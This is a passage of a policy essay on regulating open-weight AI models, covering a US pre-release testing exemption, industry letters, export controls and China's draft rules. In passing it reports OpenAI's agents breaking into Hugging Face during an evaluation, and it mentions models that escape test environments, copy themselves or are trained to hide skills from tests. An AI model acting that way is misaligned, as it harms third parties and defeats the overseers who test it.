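Supporters of the exemption can also argue that review would hurt small companies most. A developer under review has to limit its staff's use of the model, keep detailed logs and wait up to 30 days. Google can handle these demands more easily than a start-up with one product and six months of cash. The programme is voluntary, but industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

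This is a good reason to keep small developers out of the review, but not every developer that publishes weights is small. Nvidia, Meta and Amazon all publish open models and could afford a month of testing. The exemption also does nothing for a start-up that sells a capable closed model. Officials who wanted to protect small companies could exempt them by revenue, as California did with parts of SB 53, or pay for their tests.

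Some open developers doubt that the exemption helps them. According to Nolan, they worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. A hospital choosing between a reviewed closed model and an unreviewed open one might pick the closed one even if the open one were safer. The size of this effect is unknown, and customers may give the reviews little weight because the government doesn't publish them. Letting developers volunteer their open models for review would address this concern.

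### Developers who would not take part

Many of the strongest open models come from China, and the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces". "China doesn't care about that," a person familiar with the discussions told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). In the same article, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". If Chinese companies will not submit their models for testing, including open weights would burden only American developers.

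The premise about Chinese companies is probably right in general, although CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. But it doesn't justify exempting American models, which the United States can test even if it can't test Chinese ones. If an American open model would add a dangerous skill that no Chinese model yet provides, testing it could prevent harm whatever Moonshot does. If a Chinese model already provides that skill, the American one adds little risk, and a test would help establish that.

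According to Axios, officials have also considered making American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability for breaches, and cutting off US access without a licence. In November 2026 they discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI but had stopped short of restricting it, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Disclosure would tell customers which company's model they were using, but it would not affect criminals who download the same model.

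Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested another motive to Axios, saying the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Regulatory capture is a serious concern with a mandatory licence, but a weaker objection to a voluntary test that cannot block a release.

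### Why testing matters more before an irreversible release

The argument against the exemption is that developers can't repair or withdraw copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Discovering a danger a month before release is therefore far more useful to them than discovering it a month after.

The earlier two-period example shows how large the difference can be. As before, p is the chance that the model is dangerous, and the benefit is 10 per six-month period. A dangerous model does 80 in harm with open weights, or 20 if its developer keeps it closed and withdraws it after one period. This time, the developer first runs a 30-day test that always finds the danger, losing a sixth of one period's benefit (about 1.7), and releases the model only if it passes.

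| Type of release | Value of releasing at once | Value of testing first | Testing is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 20 − 30p | 18.3(1 − p) | 1/7 (14%) |
| Open-weight | 20 − 80p | 18.3(1 − p) | 1/37 (about 3%) |

With these invented numbers, a 5% chance of danger justifies testing the open model but not the closed one. Officials who could test only one kind of model would choose closed models only if they believed those were about five times as likely to be dangerous as open ones. That is possible while closed models are well ahead, but it becomes less likely as the gap narrows.

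The calculation assumes that developers act on the test result, which the framework doesn't require. If only half of them would hold back a model that failed, the limit for the open model doubles to about 5%, because releasing a dangerous model after it fails the test does as much harm as releasing one whose danger the test missed. Moonshot released Kimi K3 despite a poor assessment of its safeguards. If American developers behaved the same way, including open models in the framework would achieve little beyond warning defenders. The exemption would matter much more if the tests were mandatory and officials could act on a failure.

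Another possible objection is that the worst recent incidents involved closed models. The programmer antirez, replying to Amodei, argued that the first serious AI incident will probably happen inside a leading closed lab while it tests a new model, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. His argument supports closer oversight of what companies do with unreleased models. But the framework provides little such oversight even for closed models, since officials reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible. Open developers also train and test their models privately before publishing them, so the same accident could happen to them.

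### The July letter

Less than two weeks before the August meeting, there was a public dispute over open weights. Some US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and on 24 July a group of technology companies and organizations responded with an open letter. An early version of the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, but Anthropic did not sign.

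The letter, which also appears as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes economic and security arguments for open weights. The signatories argue that open weights let schools, factories and small businesses use advanced AI without paying for the most expensive models, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also say that defenders need models comparable to attackers' models, and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

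They also accept, unlike the usual advocates of openness, that the developer loses control of the weights after release and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". They conclude from this only that prohibition is the wrong response. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", pay for computing power and shared datasets, and tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

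That last phrase could mean harm that has already happened or a danger that testers have shown in a laboratory. The second reading is compatible with testing before release, and the signatories do praise "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". The letter contains no argument against a 30-day test, so a company could have signed it and still thought that the government should examine the most capable open models before release.

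### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In the reply, which Anthropic published, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open weights.

He distinguishes two dangers. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the models have open weights, because the government could train them in secret. To counter it, he wants tighter controls on advanced chips and action against large-scale distillation.

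The other danger is that criminals or terrorists misuse a powerful model, or that the model behaves in ways nobody intended. He thinks open weights may add to this risk because developers lose control of them. But banning American companies from using Chinese models would not help, since the people likely to launch attacks are rarely "legitimate US businesses". He instead proposes requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

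Amodei's proposal fixes the main logical fault in the August exemption because it selects models by what they can do. It also covers biology, which the June order leaves out. He expects attackers to have a strong advantage in biology because defences take years to deploy. The letter's signatories have a better case on software, where defenders can respond faster.

He doesn't explain in his reply what should happen to an open model that fails its tests. If the developer may not publish it, the rule bans the most dangerous open releases, though not open weights as a category. Such a ban may well be justified, but the developers who signed the letter would want to know who decides and on what evidence. Tests before release also can't settle every question he assigns to them. They can show how much a model helps an attacker, but whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on what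 hospitals, software companies and governments do after the release.

Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government's cooperation. He thinks it might cooperate, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too. This concession gives some support to those who say foreign developers would not comply. A purely American rule could still improve safety, but only to a limited extent.

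### What each side sells

Companies' positions mostly match their sources of income, as Axios observed in its report on the letter. Nvidia gains from open models by selling chips, and Microsoft and Amazon gain by renting computers to people who run the models, though they also sell access to closed ones. Free competitors could force Anthropic to cut its prices. Profit margins were especially important to Anthropic and OpenAI because both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

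OpenAI fits the pattern less well. Axios reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and days later OpenAI signed the letter. It sells closed models but has also published open ones. It told Axios that it supported open source within a national framework, but did not explain how this would work. Because the letter opposes only prohibition, signing it is weak evidence of what rules a company would accept.

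The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's position defensible in principle but notes that it also suits a well-funded company. Anthropic could easily afford a mandatory test that cost $2 million, for example, but the same test would ruin a start-up with $5 million. Amodei's exemption for less capable models would protect most start-ups, but not those close to the frontier, which are the greatest competitive threat to established companies.

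Some evidence suggests that Anthropic would accept costs itself. According to Axios, it endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent testing every six months, with public reports and penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those duties. But a rich company can favour an expensive rule because it hurts rivals more. Both sides have strong enough interests that officials should not rely on either side's estimate of risk or cost.

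In August, the administration chose a policy closer to Nvidia's position than to Anthropic's. Mitchell reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the framework meeting. The timing doesn't show that Huang caused the exemption, which officials may have settled on earlier for other reasons.

### Secrecy and the alternatives

Because the framework is secret, nobody outside the meetings can check how officials weighed innovation against security. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Publishing a test could help developers train a model to hide its skills or help attackers see which skills matter, but neither risk would come from publishing a rule on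 whether open models are eligible. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed a public-records request for the framework.

Others want to change who runs the tests. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants advanced AI overseen by a civilian agency whose decisions the public can question. According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, with a large role for AI companies. Neither change would settle how to treat open weights, and a regulator dominated by the largest closed companies might be a poor judge of their open competitors.

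*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a bargain that combines risk mitigation with innovation promotion. Leading companies would receive antitrust protection so that they could cooperate on security and on preventing the theft of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, but only after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

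This would make testing a condition of open release without making every developer ask for permission, since a company could decline the deal and publish as it does now. But the companies most willing to publish an untested model would probably decline, and a promised schedule would put pressure on evaluators to pass a model that was due for release. The proposal concedes that the models must be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and that the range in which both are true may be narrow.

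## Competition between states as a reason for or against release

If companies abroad build on a country's open-weight models, the country may gain customers and influence. But its rivals can also download, study and use those models without paying for the research and computing behind them. In late 2026, officials in Washington and Beijing both face this tradeoff, and each government's best decision depends partly on what the other does.

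### What a country gains and gives away

The gain from release comes from adoption, because a company that has fine-tuned a model and built products around it has some reason to stay with the same developer's later models. The Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) called it essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar case for open weights, warning that domestic rules that penalize open models would cede global leadership in them to other countries. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their weights but won trust, brand recognition and users around the world.

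It is less clear how much power this gives the Chinese state. Moonshot has no control over downloaded copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and users can easily switch to another model. The remaining influence comes from habit, any views or omissions the developer trained into the model, and users' expectation of a better version next year.

Publishing model weights also helps a country's rivals do research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that open models may help adversaries keep pace with the United States in parts of AI research, even if they lack the resources to design models from scratch. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that closed developers spend vast sums to prevent the theft or export of their weights. This protection is pointless for a model whose weights are public.

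The largest benefit China would get from an American open-weight release is the computation used to train the model. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If an American company released the weights of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, Chinese laboratories could build on a training run five times as large as their own largest. They would still need chips to run and adapt the model, but far fewer than they would need to repeat the training.

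### "If we do not release, they will"

Many people argue that withholding a model is pointless because a rival country will publish one anyway. The full argument needs five premises:

1. The rival's developers will publish a model soon, whatever the home country does.
2. Their model will be about as capable, including at dangerous tasks.
3. Their model will be no safer.
4. The rival can keep pace without the home country's model.
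5. The home country gains something when people use its model instead of the rival's.

If all five are true, withholding the model prevents no harm and gives up some influence.

The first premise was easy to defend for most of 2026, when Chinese companies led in open models and Moonshot released Kimi K3 despite a poor assessment of its safeguards. It became less certain in October, when Beijing proposed export controls on advanced models. Companies may also release open models mainly while they are behind. ChinaTalk describes openness as a way for "fast followers" to win trust, and a company that has caught up may prefer to charge for access, as Meta does with its most advanced model.

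The second premise is true for some American models but not others. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a public Chinese model, is similar in ability to Ergo, but this year's estimates put the leading Chinese open models roughly four to eight months behind the best closed American models. The argument therefore supports publishing models that a rival has already matched, but not the most advanced ones. Officials also have to check each dangerous skill separately, because two models with the same average score can differ widely in biology.

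R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily and who must look for an alternative. Even a restriction that only forces some users to look elsewhere can be valuable, because any delay gives defenders time to prepare.

The third premise has different implications for ordinary users and attackers. A hospital may be better off with an American model if the Chinese one has worse safeguards or hidden faults, so publishing the American one could improve safety in ordinary use. But an attacker will choose whichever model is most useful for the attack. Publishing a safer model doesn't remove the dangerous one, and the attacker may be able to strip the safeguards from either.

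The fourth premise is most doubtful when the home country is ahead. A Chinese laboratory could learn a lot from the published weights of an American model it lacks the chips to train, but it learns little from an American open model weaker than its own. At present much of the benefit goes to American companies, which can build on stronger Chinese open models.

The table shows how the answer changes when a premise fails. Its numbers are invented and represent what the home country's release would add in each case.

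| Rival's public model | Gain to users | Influence | Added misuse | Help to the rival | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in every respect | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Equal, but lacks one dangerous skill | 2 | 10 | −20 | 0 | −8 |
| Much weaker | 15 | 10 | −20 | −10 | −5 |

In the second case, release is worthwhile only if influence is worth more than 18, and in the third only if it is worth more than 15. The fifth premise is therefore decisive in close cases. Nobody has a good way to measure it, so an official who wants to approve a release can assume a large figure for influence.

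The rival's officials can make the same argument, so two governments can end up like the two companies that each published because they expected the other to. An agreement between the governments not to release weights would be unusually easy to monitor because, unlike a secret training run, a release is public. But if one side broke the agreement, the other could not undo the release. It also wouldn't cover models trained in secret, which Anthropic thinks may be the most dangerous.

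### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States tried to control the export of weights in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. The rule dealt mostly with chips, but it also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models.

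The Bureau of Industry and Security also had a dual mandate. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) points out that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 treats American leadership in science and technology as a requirement of national security. It also warns that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and describes the models' benefits for health care, education and food supply.

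The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, required a licence to export weights in this category to any country. BIS would normally refuse a licence for recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies from the listed places could receive the weights under an exception, but had to meet security standards if they stored them elsewhere. The rule also covered weights produced abroad using chips under American export control.

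A closed model came under the control only if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations and it was more advanced than the best published model. Under the second condition, the rule excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model on widely used tests. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes a further exclusion for closed models that a company had built from published weights, provided the additional training used no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.

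Suppose the best published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that equal computation produces equal ability.

| Model | Did it need an export licence? |
|---|---|
| The published model | No |
| Closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | No, because it was weaker than the published one |
| Closed model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Yes |
| Closed model made by adding 2 × 10²⁵ operations to the published one | No, because the addition was below 10% |
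| The 5 × 10²⁶ model, after someone published its equal | No |

According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, BIS explained that anyone who wanted to threaten the United States with AI would have "no incentive to divert" a closed model weaker than one already free to download. This reasoning measures marginal risk against a baseline that moves after every release. The paper criticizes the result as a ratchet, since each better open model frees more closed models from control.

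The criticism is right about the direction, but BIS was also right that guarding a closed model weaker than a published one would achieve little. BIS's mistake was to put no limit on the published model that set the threshold. Any developer in the world, including one in Beijing, could raise the threshold by publishing a stronger model. An American company could even have done so deliberately to make its other models easier to export.

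Measuring by computation caused another problem. If an efficient developer published a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, a less efficient company might have needed 2 × 10²⁶ to reach the same ability. Read literally, the rule would still have required a licence for the second company's closed model, even though anyone could download an equally good one.

The rule did not affect any open model, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. BIS also did not think that any existing closed model met the criteria in January 2025, though it expected some to do so soon. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but BIS announced that month, under President Trump, that it would not enforce it. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in a new regulation stating that the old one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access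 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The control on weights therefore does not show whether such a control works.

### What export law can reach

Export law normally requires a licence before an item goes to a particular country or customer, but publication has no particular recipient for officials to check. American export rules generally don't cover technology or software that its owner has published, and posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. Uploading weights to Hugging Face therefore makes them available abroad and takes them outside the rules. Congress could change this, but a new law might face the free-speech objections that commenters raised with NTIA, and officials would have to act before the upload.

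A closed model is much easier to control than an open-weight one. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The episode shows how much harm a hasty control can do, since American customers lost access too.

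Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if officials apply them at the right points. The obvious point is computer chips, which are physical objects with buyers and delivery addresses. A laboratory without enough chips can't train a leading model, and so can't publish one.

For years, companies could avoid the chip controls by renting computing capacity instead of buying chips. BIS had advised that selling this capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods or software, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Diffusion Rule closed part of this gap by treating some cloud services for training advanced models as likely to lead to an unlicensed export of the weights. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* explains that scrapping the rule without a replacement reopened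 the gap.

BIS released the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it was due to take effect on publication three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also applies to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA reports that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS will judge applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

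If each of the 750 chips allowed under the limit performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, together they perform roughly 2.6 × 10²² a day.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 4 months |
| Largest Chinese models so far | 2 × 10²⁵ | About 2 years |
| The Diffusion Rule's minimum | 10²⁶ | About 10½ years |

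A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power to train a respectable model without triggering the rule, but not enough to compete at the frontier. It might rent more from several unconnected data centres, though splitting a training run between them would be slow and difficult. The limit does almost nothing to stop anyone running a finished model, since even Ergo needs at most sixteen data-centre processors.

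*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS says the restrictions will make it harder for companies in countries of concern to train advanced models. An American open release works against this aim if the model is stronger than anything those companies could train themselves, because they get the model without needing the chips to train it. The two policies are compatible only while American open models stay at or below the level that Chinese laboratories can reach on their own, which current US law does not require.

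The new rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers to regulate remote computing. BIS then issued the rule without that act.

### American policy on Chinese open models

Chip controls may slow the development of future Chinese models, but American companies can already download the current ones. In response, the House advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September 2026. The bill would encourage the use of American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

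According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the bill would promote "qualified" open models in domestic and foreign commerce and require regular public announcements about risks from models made by foreign adversaries. The bill's sponsor, Representative Gabe Evans, says these models pose growing dangers to national security and the economy. Global Times criticizes the bill for "blatant double standards".

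The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the complaint has some merit. Warnings help buyers most when they can compare products. If officials announced that a Chinese model obeys requests to write attack software but never tested an American model for the same fault, a buyer might switch to something just as bad. The August exemption makes this more likely, because American open models are also exempt from testing before release. Congress could fix the problem by requiring the same tests and public reports for every widely used open model. A warning about data going to China would still apply only to some products, and far more to a Chinese company's app than to weights a bank runs on its own machines.

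A procurement ban is narrower. It stops government agencies from buying or using certain models, but doesn't stop private companies or criminals. It can protect official work from hidden faults and give American developers a guaranteed customer.

Sanctions would go further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the summer that the White House could sanction Chinese laboratories that publish leading open models, SiliconANGLE reports. Sanctions on Moonshot could stop American hosting companies from paying it for the right to sell Kimi, but attackers could still use the copies already in circulation. The main effect on safety would be indirect, because Moonshot might publish less if it lost its licence income from large hosts. The benefit to the United States would then depend on whether Moonshot's next model would help American attackers more than American companies.

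### China's own two aims

Chinese officials usually describe their dual mandate as "development and security". The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so the phrase can cover protection from foreign rivals as well as from accidents and misuse. President Xi Jinping addressed both aims in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that he urged his audience to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source" but also warned about AI's advance.

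Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026).

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. They invited comments until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately, which ChinaTalk calls unprecedented for a draft. The table compares the draft's main test for large models with the American rule of 2025.

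| | AI Diffusion Rule | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least 10²⁶ operations | At least 10²⁶ operations |
| Size | Not considered | At least 2 trillion weights |
| Standing | More advanced than the best published model | In the world's top ten on performance, usage, safety or another measure |
| How the tests combine | A model had to meet both | A model needs to meet only one |
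| Weights already public | Free | Free |
| New open releases | Free | May need a licence, possibly automatic |

No released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, but ChinaTalk counts four with at least 2 trillion weights, including Kimi K3. The size test works well for Chinese models, which often, like DeepSeek-V3, take little computation to train for their size. But a developer can easily avoid it by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights. The ranking test is harder to predict, because a small, cheap model could meet it by being popular.

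The draft would also prohibit the export of some AI systems. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, these include systems that are very successful at writing and running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying themselves, as well as models trained on "core data", whose disclosure could gravely threaten the country. No licence could authorize the export of such a system unless it was already public. If officials count open publication as an export, the ban would be a safety limit based on what a model can do, and stricter than anything the United States now applies to open weights. A successor to GLM-5.3 with stronger hacking skills might fall under it.

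It is not yet clear how officials will treat publication. The interim rules require registration when a company licenses technology abroad, which an open licence arguably does worldwide. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government has promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports involving open-source AI. Colville asks whether such licences would be mere paperwork or a new means of control. Even with automatic licensing, officials would learn which models companies planned to publish, and could later make approval harder to get.

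The Commerce Ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That explanation fits the ban on powerful hacking systems but fits the top-ten test less well, because a model's popularity or training efficiency is weak evidence of its danger. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on leading models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property, but notes that Xi treats such protection as part of national security. Both motives are probably real, and each could lead Beijing to restrict its best models.

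The draft rules may speed up releases in the short run. ChinaTalk notes that they exempt technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive. The draft has not stopped such releases so far. In November, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the size threshold. American officials who assume that Chinese companies will always publish their models should still prepare in case they stop.

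### Countries that depend on other countries' models

Most countries have no leading developer and rely on models from abroad. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are building language models, and 40 of those disclose their method. Seventeen started from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model and four did both, so 23 of the 40 depend at least partly on somebody else's release.

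Governments often call such projects "sovereign AI". Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that Europe would only exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. Europe would then depend on China for future models, but a ministry with its own copy of Kimi K3 could keep using it even if Beijing banned every later release.

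CNAS describes the October draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longstanding support for open weights. If China did stop releasing them, countries that depend on its models would keep the ones they have but lose future improvements. If open models were four months behind closed ones when all new open releases ended, a country that relied on them would be 16 months behind a year later, and its old model might no longer withstand attacks that use newer models.

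The loss would be smaller if China alone stopped publishing weights, because Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Mistral also publish them. At first, users would lose whatever advantage Kimi has over the next best open model. Over time they might lose more, because American companies would face less competition and could publish less or attach stricter licences.

Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the proposed controls would not cover many services offered through interfaces, websites and apps. An Indian company could therefore keep using a Chinese model on the developer's servers, but might not be able to download the next version. This may hardly matter for a translation app, but a bank that must keep its customers' records in India would have to stay with an older model or switch suppliers. According to The Straits Times, running a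 covered model on servers outside China would also count as an export, though a Chinese provider that owned the servers might get an automatic licence.

A government can reduce the damage by keeping copies of the models it uses and testing its software on base models from more than one country. Both cost little compared with training a leading model. Neither replaces a supplier that keeps publishing, so the United States and China have some reason to make credible promises about future releases. Just Security argues that export controls can still gain time but no longer determine who leads in AI, and that the United States should ask whether it will remain the main platform for innovation and adoption abroad. On that view, an American company that releases one open-weight model and then stops gains little lasting influence for its country, while rivals keep the weights.

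## Public support for open weights, with safety conditions

A country that wants others to keep building on its open models needs a steady supply of them, and its government may decide to help pay for it. A government that supports a release, rather than just permitting it, gives the developer something it wants, such as money, computing time, customers or legal protection, and can ask for something in return.

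### What a government can ask for when it pays

Officials usually need a law and some proof of danger to forbid a release, but they need neither to deny a grant, because applicants normally have to show that their projects deserve the money. If an applicant lacks evidence of safety, officials can fund someone else. The free-speech objection to restricting publication is also weaker for grant conditions, since a developer who dislikes the terms can turn down the money and publish anyway.

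A government can also reasonably decline to fund a model it has no good reason to ban. If an equally dangerous model is already public, blocking a new one achieves little, but the money for the new one might pay for a safer model instead.

A funder that provides the computing power for training can also set terms before training starts. It can require the developer to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Officials who first see a finished model can't do this, and removing what the model has already learned is very hard.

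The main weakness of conditional support is that developers can turn it down. Suppose publishing a model is worth 100 to a company, selling it only through an interface is worth 60, and shelving it is worth nothing. The government offers support worth 40 if the company first pays 5 for a safety test and promises not to publish a model that fails. The table shows the highest chance of failing the test at which the company would still accept the offer.

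| What happens if the model fails | Company accepts if its chance of failure is below |
|---|---|
| It returns the support and shelves the model | 25% |
| It keeps the support and shelves the model | 35% |
| It returns the support but can sell the model through an interface | 44% |
| It keeps the support and can sell the model through an interface | 88% |

The companies most likely to fail the safety tests are the ones that decline public support, and they can still publish their weights untested. Harsh terms make this worse. A government that lets a company sell access to a failed model through an interface will attract riskier developers, which helps if the aim is to keep dangerous weights from being published. But no grant will attract a developer who is sure that its model would fail and that publishing is worth far more than the support, so only a legal duty could stop that release.

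### The US AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives four reasons to support open models. Start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, businesses and agencies can use them with data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and academic researchers need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The fourth reason is strategic, since open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and the administration wants leading ones "founded on American values".

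The plan leaves the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer" but says the government should create a supportive environment. It recommends five actions.

| Recommended action | Who would do it | Could officials attach safety conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a financial market for computing power | Science and standards agencies, with industry | Hardly, because anyone could buy |
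| Give researchers more access to companies' computing, models, data and software | The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, with technology companies | Yes, in the terms of access |
| Prepare NAIRR for lasting operation | Not specified | Yes, in its permanent rules |
| Publish a new national plan for AI research and development | The White House science office | Yes, by making safeguards a priority for funding |
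| Bring people together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses | NTIA | Yes, by promoting only tested models |

The proposed market for computing power would offer an alternative to the long contracts that large cloud providers often require from heavy users. Most universities and many start-ups can't afford these contracts. On a spot market they could buy computing for immediate use, and on a forward market they could agree now on a price for computing they will need later. The market would help developers of closed models just as much. Only the NTIA action mentions open models, and none of the five actions funds a particular release.

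The open-weight section sets no criteria for which models deserve support, such as a capability threshold or a requirement to test a model before publication. A separate section assigns CAISI to evaluate the national security risks of advanced models, and another proposes a research programme, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, on understanding and controlling AI systems. The administration thus gave the jobs of promoting innovation and reducing risk to separate bodies, and the open-weight section doesn't make support depend on CAISI's findings.

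Because of that separation, CAISI had evaluated several Chinese open models by late 2026, while the August framework left open models out of testing before release. Tech Brew suggests that one reason for the exclusion is that people can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, so a review of the original model would mean little. That is a better reason to test the model without its safeguards than to skip testing. An agency that gives out computing time could require such a test without waiting for the White House to change the framework.

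*Build an American Third-Path for AI*, a commentator's newsletter, argues that the administration's support for open models has not yet produced a steady supply of them. It calls the American efforts "a collection of projects rather than a true ecosystem" because nobody is accountable for them and they have no predictable release schedule. It lists four projects, of which only the first involves public money: a public-private award to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), OpenAI's gpt-oss, a coalition led by Nvidia to build an open frontier model, and Inkling, the first general-purpose open-weight model from the start-up Thinking Machines.

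### What $152 million can buy

Under that award, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia have committed $152 million to Ai2 for open AI infrastructure that can handle several kinds of data and support scientific research. Leading models cost so much that a project of this size will probably stay some way behind them. A strict safety limit would then be easy to accept, because the project's models would seldom reach it.

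Science funders also have reason to ask for more than weights. Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* quotes Landay, who says open weights answer "Can I run this?", whereas open source answers whether people can trust a model, improve it and build on it. Ai2 already publishes data and code with its OLMo models. If funders required this, it would be much easier to enforce a condition that developers remove dangerous material from training data, because outsiders could search the data for it. With weights alone, they can only test what the model seems to know.

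However, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that publishing training data with the weights can make it easier to retrain a model for harmful purposes. The danger is smaller if the developer first filters out the most hazardous documents. A funder could therefore require developers to filter the data before training and publish the filtered version afterwards.

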